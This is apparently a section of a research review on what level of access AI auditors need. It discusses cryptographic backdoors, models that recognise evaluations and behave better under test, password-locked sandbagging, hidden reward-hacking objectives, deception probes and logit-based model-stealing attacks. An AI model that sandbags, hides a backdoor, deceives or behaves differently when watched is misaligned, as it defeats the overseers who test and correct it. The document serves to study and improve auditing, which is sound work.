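The second construction hides the backdoor even from people with full access. It works on a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, known as random Fourier features. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed. Training sets only the final weights, which combine the hidden units into a yes-or-no decision. A dishonest trainer instead draws the hidden weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit's value, which flips the decision.

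To distinguish these weights from honestly random ones, an auditor would have to solve lattice problems. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any computer and have used them to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An auditor with all the weights and training data can still be unable to tell the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of units like the one in the toy example.

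Reading the weights therefore cannot guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, so a white-box audit can miss one, as a black-box audit can. White-box access is still better than queries alone, because an auditor with the weights can run every query that a black-box auditor can, and can also find the toy's triangle and perhaps the signature check. The result is also a reason to look at how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training, or that the trainer prove it drew them honestly. They also analyse a defence that needs only queries, which adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs. It works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it.

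The construction also covers only networks whose first layer keeps its randomly drawn values, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The trigger is the same secret pattern for every input, so comparing one leaked example with its original reveals it.

### Flaws that nobody hid on purpose

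All of these impossibility results depend on a worst case, and the usual reply is that real flaws are rarely that bad. Srivastava accepts this and says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like the ones in the proofs. The difficulty of finding a flaw depends mainly on whether it leaves any trace on inputs that do not trigger it. An encrypted trigger leaves none, but a refusal that fails once in 1,000 tries leaves a trace in the token probabilities, and rewording the request may make it fail more often. If most accidental flaws are like this, a good searcher will beat the 3/n bound by a wide margin.

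A flaw can stay hidden from queries without cryptography. The toy network contains none, but outside its triangle y is exactly x1, so no output there hints at the problem. A model that detects it is being tested can also hide a flaw that nobody planted.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors planted through training data, where the attacker can teach the model a trigger rule only by labelling examples as triggers or ordinary inputs. If training on those labels installs the rule, then a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, an easy secret rule became installable and recoverable together, while attempts to install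 or recover a cryptographically hard rule did no better than chance. Kaneko's theorem does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, which work through the random numbers or the weights directly.

Kaneko's defender has full access to the weights, but the proof relies on the labelled examples and a known training procedure. It does not cover how to detect a backdoor. Kaneko notes that white-box access does not by itself supply representative triggers, and suggests getting them from adversarial testing or incident investigations. A defender who has never seen the backdoor activate still has to find the first trigger.

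## Models and developers that behave differently under test

A backdoor in a model has no effect until someone supplies its trigger. For a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, ordinary use is the trigger. Auditors have trouble reproducing ordinary use because whatever they send is part of a test, and sending more queries does not solve this. A developer can create a similar gap between tests and ordinary use by giving auditors a different system from the one customers get.

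### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research and AVERI based their May 2026 case for deeper access on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models mention this in their chain of thought, so an auditor who can read it can count the cases. According to their developers' system cards, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark speculated during tests that they might be in one. Other models may recognise a test without writing about it, and only their activations could show this. Apollo and AVERI worry most about a model that recognises tests and can deceive, since it could look harmless to every evaluator and act differently after release. They want evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and that it materially affects every black-box result.

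Developers can produce this awareness without meaning to. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from three successive stages of its training. The share of answers that mentioned being tested was similar after the first two stages and much higher after the last, which rewarded the model for answers that software could check. Feng and colleagues suggest that such training may teach a model to anticipate what a grader will reward.

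### Editing o3's reasoning

The main behavioural evidence comes from a project on scheming that Apollo ran with OpenAI and published in September 2025. The testers measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and whether the rate depended on what o3 had written about being in a test. They deleted or added passages about testing in o3's written reasoning, then had it continue from the edited text. When they removed such passages, the covert-action rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and when they added them, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

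The starting rates differ, probably because the testers could delete passages expressing suspicion only from runs where o3 had written them, and added them to runs where it had not. If so, the results are consistent, since o3 misbehaved about as often after the passages were deleted as in the runs that never had them. Inserting passages had only about half the effect of deleting them, so o3's own suspicions may have involved more than the sentences that expressed them.

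These figures come from Apollo's 2026 restatement, which gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. They describe one model, o3, in test scenarios, so even the 24 per cent does not estimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The model is also now more than a year old.

The experiment also requires less than white-box access, because a developer could let an auditor edit the chain of thought without exposing activations or weights. To justify access to activations, Apollo and AVERI need evidence about awareness that does not appear in the text, and they cite Claude Mythos Preview as an example.

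### Reading awareness from activations

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports on automated audits, in which another AI model leads the target through invented scenarios. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned an evaluation. A grader then marked each of the target's turns for stated awareness of being tested. To look for unstated awareness, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The verbaliser read the activations at a single position just before each response, and Anthropic graded its descriptions.

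The card's text gives the totals, and *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page of notes on the card, gives the finer split from its chart.

| Finding | Share of the model's turns |
| --- | --- |
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Apollo and AVERI compare turns where the model showed only unstated awareness of being tested (6.5 per cent) with turns where it showed only stated awareness (0.8 per cent). Including the turns with both, the model mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns.

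The verbaliser clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model wrote about being tested (0.3 out of 1.1). The model may have recognised the test only while writing its response, after the reading was taken. Even so, if the tool misses most of the cases that can be confirmed from the text, its count of the cases that can't be is uncertain and may be too low.

It could also be lower. As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its programming tool, and found signs of unstated awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. False alarms therefore seem rare in everyday programming, but the audit scenarios were much more dramatic, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms may be more common in real high-stakes conversations. In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant for a darknet market and refused to order weapons-grade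 uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The model may have recognised a test, or the verbaliser may describe a request this way because it resembles many tests.

The rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic found unstated awareness in 6.5 per cent of turns but 28.7 per cent of conversations. None of these figures can be compared with o3's, which measure how often the model misbehaved.

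Anthropic's other tool was a probe built from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described the situation as a test. Anthropic calls it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that such a probe can respond to a prompt's layout rather than to whether it is a test. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. When her training data included both layouts for both kinds of prompt, the error fell to 7.2 per cent. But neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety test sets as a test. Either Llama does not recognise those prompts as tests or the probes cannot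 detect it when Llama does, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed the activations of six open models for signs that a prompt was a test. At its best layer, each probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random chat message over 70 per cent of the time. Yet the probe readings barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations was a better predictor. An auditor who gets activations therefore also needs time and known examples to check the probes.

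### What steering changed

Steering tests whether the internal signs of awareness affect behaviour. Anthropic tried it on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, with a slightly different set of scenarios. Staff used pairs of prompts to derive three directions, about an agent recognising a test, someone monitoring its outputs, and an agent behaving differently when observed. They turned each down while the audits ran. As a control, they did the same with directions from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. With the awareness directions turned down, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, though still less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

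Most of the increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to Apollo and AVERI's argument, which is about loss of control, where deception and power-seeking matter more than cooperation with misuse.

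An earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar result. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic weakened internal features such as one for "fake or suspicious content", and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But Anthropic had picked features that grew stronger during alignment training, so weakening them may have undone some of that training as well as reducing the model's awareness of being tested.

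Feng and colleagues tested for this sort of confusion in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found the hidden units whose activations differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and sentences that did not, then held those units at their average value for the sentences that did not. The model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it had not mentioned a test before the units were held. With 30,000 units held, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent when random units were held instead.

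They then held the same units but preserved the part of the units' output that pushes the model towards refusing. From the difference, they estimate that directly weakening this push caused about half of the lost refusals. The missing text about tests explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the loss. Unstated awareness of being tested could account for at most the remaining 39 to 47 per cent.

The same thing could have happened in Mythos Preview. A direction for recognising tests may overlap with one for refusing, and turning down the first would then make the model more cooperative with misuse, where Anthropic saw the largest effect. Directions about trains would not reveal this, because they are unrelated to refusal. QwQ-32B is a much smaller model and may work differently. An outside evaluator could run Feng and colleagues' check on Mythos Preview if they could read and change its activations,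 but not if they had only a steering switch set up by Anthropic.

### How far the argument goes

Apollo stands to gain from deeper access, and its claim that awareness of being tested always distorts black-box results goes further than its evidence. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that prompted the most unstated awareness and the rest. Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. The works Heidari and colleagues cite include Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*.

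The tests themselves have some problems that white-box access would not fix. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Researchers who run such tests replied that the criticism did not apply to every test, and the institute had credited one 2024 paper with a strong control.

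Auditors can also try to make their tests less recognisable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that it disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt. An auditor can rewrite a prompt without special access, but checking whether the rewrite worked is harder. Most of the open models in that study hardly ever mentioned tests, so the researchers had to look at activations. This is a better argument for access than the o3 figures. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 still describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalised.

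### Developers who show auditors something else

A developer can mislead an auditor even if the model responds to auditors and other users in the same way. One way is fairwashing, which means making an unfair system look fair by manipulating the evidence. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and an auditor submits 500 applications from each group. If the developer's software recognises the auditor's account, it can turn 50 of the 300 recommendations for men into rejections and 50 of the 300 rejections for women into recommendations. The auditor then counts 250 recommendations in each group and reports no gap. The developer changed one answer in ten, and each changed answer looks as plausible as the others.

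The developer could connect the auditor to a different model, perhaps a more cautious one or one behind stricter filters. It could also learn the audit questions in advance and train the model to answer them well. Either can happen without bad intent, if the model is updated during an evaluation or published test questions end up in the training data.

Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that a company under audit can manipulate the evidence, and other studies on how to detect such manipulation. That research does not show that developers of leading models do this.

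An auditor can run several checks with queries alone. One is to send the same applications from an account that looks like a customer's and compare the answers. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to compare rates over many answers. If the audited version refuses a request 90 per cent of the time and the public version 80 per cent, about 200 answers from each give roughly a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The auditor can also test whether a model was trained on the audit questions by writing new ones of similar difficulty. A model that passes 95 of 100 old questions and 70 of 100 new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

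Before release there are no customers, so auditors can't make the comparison with a customer's account, but internal access can help. In simulations with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found internal access decisive for catching a developer that answers one query with the model's response to another. But if the developer's own software supplies the activations, a dishonest developer could fake those too.

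An auditor with a verified copy of the weights, known to be the version the developer will release, can run the model without the developer's software, so the developer cannot alter the answers or substitute another model during the audit. The developer could still have trained the model on the audit questions, because the effects of that training are in the weights. A model that recognises tests will still recognise them on the auditor's computer.

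Customers also use more than the weights, because a developer's service can add filters and change settings. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two versions of an open model, which was possible because anyone can download its weights. One version ran on the developer's own service, with a filter and with reasoning switched on. The other ran the official weights on another company's machines, without the filter and with reasoning off. Because both settings differed, either could explain a difference in behaviour, and a result for the bare weights may not hold for someone using the developer's service. For a closed model, the auditor would also need proof that the company's servers run the audited weights for its customers, which a copy of the weights cannot provide.

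## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

Researchers can test whether deeper access leads to better audits by planting a flaw in a model and recording which auditors find it. Because they know the flaw is there, they can count how often auditors miss it, which nobody can do for a commercial model. Since 2025, several groups have run such experiments, using human teams, AI agents or small trained detectors as the auditors.

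### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to hack its rewards, which means earning high marks from a grading system in ways its designers did not intend. They also trained it to conceal this, then gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about access, because the fourth team, which could only send queries, failed.

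The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data alone may have been enough. Sheshadri and colleagues took one of their methods from this paper. That method trains a model on documents that describe the behaviour they want it to show. If the training data in the game contained similar documents, a team could have found the objective by searching the text. To isolate what the weights contributed, an experiment would need one team with queries and the data, and another with the weights and no data.

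Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the query-only team a quarter of the time.

The paper also introduced user persona sampling, an auditing technique that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The auditor arranges the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned not to reveal certain information in its replies may reveal it in these messages.

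### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, where a model hides its true capabilities. A sandbagging model would produce a false negative in any test for dangerous skills. In the final game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which ones sandbagged.

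The red team made each sandbagger by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless the input contained a password. Cedar's password was a string of otherwise unused tokens. Oak's password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools. The red team also gave Oak and two of the honest models odd habits to misdirect suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 example answers. The table gives the team's overall credence that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this credence was at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger or at most 50 per cent for an honest model.

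| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would have averaged two and a half in each. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to release. Its one success in that phase, Oak, was partly luck, because the team was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test where Oak was doing its best.

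Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking puzzles. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a jump in score did not prove sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the score after training is more useful whether or not the model was sandbagging.

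The blue team in this game had the raw weights throughout, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe the game as one where black-box access was insufficient. The team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting because it did not trust its probes, even though they would have led to somewhat better verdicts. The probes had raised false alarms over habits such as double negatives, and the team had no good way to check them.

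The two phases don't cleanly compare levels of access either, because the same people worked on the same five models for longer. The rules also favoured internal methods, because Taylor and colleagues let the red team train its models to defeat black-box detection but not detectors that read activations. The game does support giving auditors a fine-tuning interface, though Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to elicit than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

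### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

People can't repeat an auditing game once they have learned the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

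The agent could chat with the model in every set-up. One set-up offered only chat, and twelve others each added one tool or set of tools. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set-up. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were black-box. The agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs with a tool that had the model continue raw text without chat formatting, 53.2 per cent with user persona sampling, and 51.6 per cent with prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. Auditors would need a developer's permission to use some of these tools, since ordinary chat products don't let customers write the model's half of the conversation.

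The white-box tools included steering and three ways of turning activations into readable clues, one of which was the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often name. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3 per cent overall, because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent investigated those faults.

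These figures do not show that black-box access is better, because the comparison partly measures how much help each technique got. The three winning techniques came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. Without it, they scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, slightly below chat alone. The tools that read activations worked from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The agent also never had black-box and white-box tools together, as a real white-box auditor would.

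Sheshadri and colleagues call their most general finding the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good clues when tested alone and still not help an investigator. One model cheated on coding tests by hardcoding the expected results. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. Agents given the plain text-completion tool did not use it in two thirds of runs.

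*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests auditing tools on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An AI auditor gets one chance to guess the word, and the only difference between conditions is what each tool extracted. This isolates the effect of the tool better but gives less evidence about how a real investigation would go.

An investigator can also rely too much on internal evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), a language model wrote audit reports that had to tie their claims to passages of text. When it received evidence from inside the audited model, it cited that evidence more, but it also misused it more often and tied its claims to the text less well. Some reports still read plausibly in a control condition that shuffled the evidence to make it meaningless. Packages that combined internal evidence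 with text passages looked more promising, but they were also larger, which may explain the gain.

### Tests that modify the model

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) responds to the objection that fine-tuning a model until it misbehaves proves little about a product that customers cannot fine-tune. Che and colleagues tested models whose developers had tried to remove harmful knowledge or strengthen refusals. They used both tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations, and attacks that change only its input.

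Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out input attacks. An auditor could therefore use tampering to estimate how a model would fare against prompts nobody has thought of yet, which queries alone can't do directly. Che and colleagues also found that a few underlying numbers could summarise a model's resistance to the whole range of attacks, which helps explain why one attack would predict another.

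The result applies to some tampering attacks, and auditors would have to know which ones. They can use a correlation to identify which models are likely to be weaker, but not to estimate the chance that a particular customer will find a working prompt. Auditors don't need such an inference for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can tamper with it.

### Trading access for queries and compute

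An auditor who can't get a model's activations might be able to make up for them with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying all three together. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to make one kind of judgement. They varied how much of the model's internals it saw, how many examples it got, and how many weights it had, and trained it 64 times for each combination.

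The experiments measure compute only by the number of weights in the probe, which ranged from 500 to 200,000. Even the largest probe was tiny next to a language model, so the results don't show what an auditor could do with enough computing power to fine-tune the audited model or run thousands of AI investigators against it.

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of yes decisions. Training rewarded a large gap in some classifiers and penalised it in others. The probe was trained on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested on 253 new ones.

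More queries and a larger probe reduced the average error more than access to the classifier's internals did. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 weights, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Adding the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap is defined by the outputs and the auditor mostly lacks enough of them. Estimating the gap by simple counting also requires many outputs. With 50 people per group and yes rates near one half, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 5,000 people per group.

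The second task was to catch a developer that answers one input with the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this. For each input, they chose a substitute that received the opposite decision with similar confidence and resembled the original as closely as possible.

They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no decisions, the probe stayed at 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05.

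Access was decisive because nothing else came close to replacing it. But the gains averaged only about 0.69, and that average includes some very poorly equipped probes. The result also depends on skilful cheating. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes by closeness alone, the raw scores were suspiciously near zero, and access to those scores was enough for near-perfect detection.

### One trade-off curve, with numbers

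The third task was to judge whether a reply from one of four open language models was a lie. For training, Goyal and colleagues used replies to simple true-or-false questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

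The probe always received the question and the reply. With more access, it also received a summary of the reply's token probabilities, then activations from up to six layers, starting near the output. Goyal and colleagues draw a curve through combinations of resources that give equally good audits. The table shows three points on one such curve for Mistral 24B, using their largest probe.

| What the probe received | Labelled replies for training | AUROC |
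| --- | --- | --- |
| Text and token probabilities | 3,000 | 0.883 |
| The same, plus one layer of activations | 180 | 0.884 |
| The same, plus four layers of activations | 100 | 0.885 |

One layer of activations therefore replaced 2,820 labelled replies, and the next three layers together replaced another 80. Without token probabilities, the probe reached only 0.798 with all 3,000 replies, so the curve does not extend to an auditor who has only text. With token probabilities, 560 replies were enough to score 0.823.

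A developer who refuses to release Mistral's activations could therefore offer far more labelled replies instead, but for Qwen 72B those replies would be a poor substitute.

| Model | 3,000 replies, text and token probabilities | 100 replies, with one layer of activations added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

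For Gemma, the extra replies almost exactly made up for the missing layer, but for Llama and Qwen, no amount of data tested was enough. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access rule calibrated on one model may be wrong for another. Drawing the curve also requires activations, so an outsider who has been refused them cannot find out how much data would make up for not having them.

Two features of the experiment probably make white-box access look more useful than it is. Each model answered only about 300 different training questions, so the larger data sets mostly repeated the same questions, and 3,000 replies to new questions might have helped more. The activations also came from runs that included the hidden instructions, which the probe was not given as text, so the probe could partly be detecting that the model had been told to lie. Auditors can often get the system prompt by asking for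 it, and a model that lies without being told to has no such instruction to detect.

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, found a smaller benefit. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, the white-box deception detectors it tested were only slightly better than the black-box ones.

### Lies the probe had not met

Goyal and colleagues then tested their probes on other kinds of lie without retraining them. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on to 0.67 on the new kinds.

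In one new setting, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by choosing a different letter from the one it gave under neutral conditions. On Llama, the probe scored 0.411 with the reply text, 0.570 with token probabilities and 0.492 with all the activations. The pattern was the same on Mistral. Goyal and colleagues suggest that activations carry details specific to the lies used in training, so the probe learns those details instead of something common to all lies.

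More access still helped in other settings. When models claimed a personality trait opposite to the one they normally claimed, access to all the activations raised the score from 0.725 to 0.806 on Llama and from 0.654 to 0.793 on Gemma. When users with a harmful purpose asked Qwen only whether it knew an answer, the score rose from 0.628 to 0.870. Extra training replies had always helped on the familiar lies, but once the probe had activations, they slightly lowered the average score on new ones.

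An auditor looking for deception in a commercial model is in this second situation, because nobody has a labelled collection of the lies that model might tell for its own reasons. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 is therefore more relevant to a real audit than any of the scores on familiar lies. It is also a reason for caution about substituting data for access, or access for data, since both improved the probe mainly on the task it was trained on.

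### What a planted flaw can show about a real one

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find with access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that training a model on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of its activations. White-box tools may detect that change, but a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not produce one.

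The sandbagging models may also be unusually hard to detect from the outside. The institute's red team trained sandbagging directly into them, so they had no need to reason about it, and their written reasoning would not have revealed it. Taylor and colleagues think this assumption was probably too pessimistic for the systems of 2025, which often had to work out such a plan in text. However, a real model that understood its own strategy might resist attempts to bring out its abilities, unlike a password-locked model.

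These experiments also need clean models for comparison, because an auditor who suspects every model will find every planted flaw. In Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty experiments, even auditors who knew both the politician and the triggering condition had trouble telling the trained models from the untrained ones. The smallest trained model showed loyal-looking behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 runs, compared with 70 per cent for the same model without the training. In their tests of clinical models, Liu and Yang gave their AI auditor the weights of two clean networks and none of the flawed ones, so their finding that weights hardly helped doesn't show whether weights help to find a flaw.

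Planted flaws are most useful for comparing auditors under known conditions, and those conditions affect success more than the tools do. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged across tools, on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool, black-box or white-box, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a hidden flaw would resemble.

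## How logits, activations and gradients reveal a model's secrets

The internal values that help an auditor could also help a competitor. With enough of a model's logits, activations or gradients, an outsider can work out parts of its design, recover text that other people typed into it, or train a cheaper model to imitate it, without stealing the weights. Developers already take some of these risks when they sell access to customers, so the added risk of deeper access comes from what an auditor could learn that a customer couldn't.

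### What plain text gives away

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a model's capabilities can be copied with a few thousand queries, for tens of dollars. It cites Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models that gained substantial abilities by training on the outputs of commercial ones. Providers forbid distillation in their terms of service but struggle to prevent it, because a query sent to collect training data looks like any other.

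*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an attacker by how many queries it can send and how many different prompts it can use. An auditor looking for rare flaws needs as many of both, so a query limit that stopped copying would also stop the audit. But any customer can collect the same answers, so an auditor who only sends queries adds little to the risk of copying.

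The raw chain of thought is more sensitive, because some developers show customers only a summary of it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether summaries protect the original reasoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Small student models that learned from the summaries and then trained further by trial and error did about as well as students that had learned from the full reasoning. This comparison excluded Gemini. If the result holds generally, giving an auditor the raw reasoning leaks little more than the summaries already do. However, the experiment did not cover the providers' most capable models, and the students had at most 3 billion weights.

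Reasoning can also contain users' secrets. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) decoded the hidden reasoning from real sessions that people had published online and found passwords that programs use to log in to services. An auditor might find such passwords in logs of customers' sessions, but not in a model's reasoning about the auditor's own prompts.

### How logits reveal a model's width

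In its last step, a language model multiplies a hidden vector of d numbers by a matrix W with one row per token, which gives one logit per token. The number d is the model's width. In Meta's open model LLaMA 7B, 4,096 hidden numbers produce 32,000 logits, so the logits cannot vary independently.

Suppose a model has five tokens, A to E, and d = 2. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). An outsider sends three prompts and sees only the logits.

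| Prompt | Hidden vector (not visible) | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. Every further prompt will also give a row that is a mixture of the first two, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the model's width.

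The outsider also learns how the tokens' logits relate, for example that C's is always the sum of A's and B's. These relations nearly determine W, but if the developer doubled the first column of W and halved the first hidden number, every logit would stay the same. The outsider can therefore recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown d-by-d matrix.

In real data, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact mixture of the others. Attackers instead compute the table's singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. With slightly more than 2,048 full sets of logits from Pythia 1.4B, an open model, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found the drop almost exactly at the model's true width of 2,048.

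### The attacks on OpenAI's models

Commercial interfaces did not return full sets of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to block a word. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to add a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that originally ranked first. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits after the bias is added, so subtracting the known bias gave the original difference. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, covering every token takes 25,000 queries per prompt, but finding the model's width requires logits for only slightly more tokens than the width itself.

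| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
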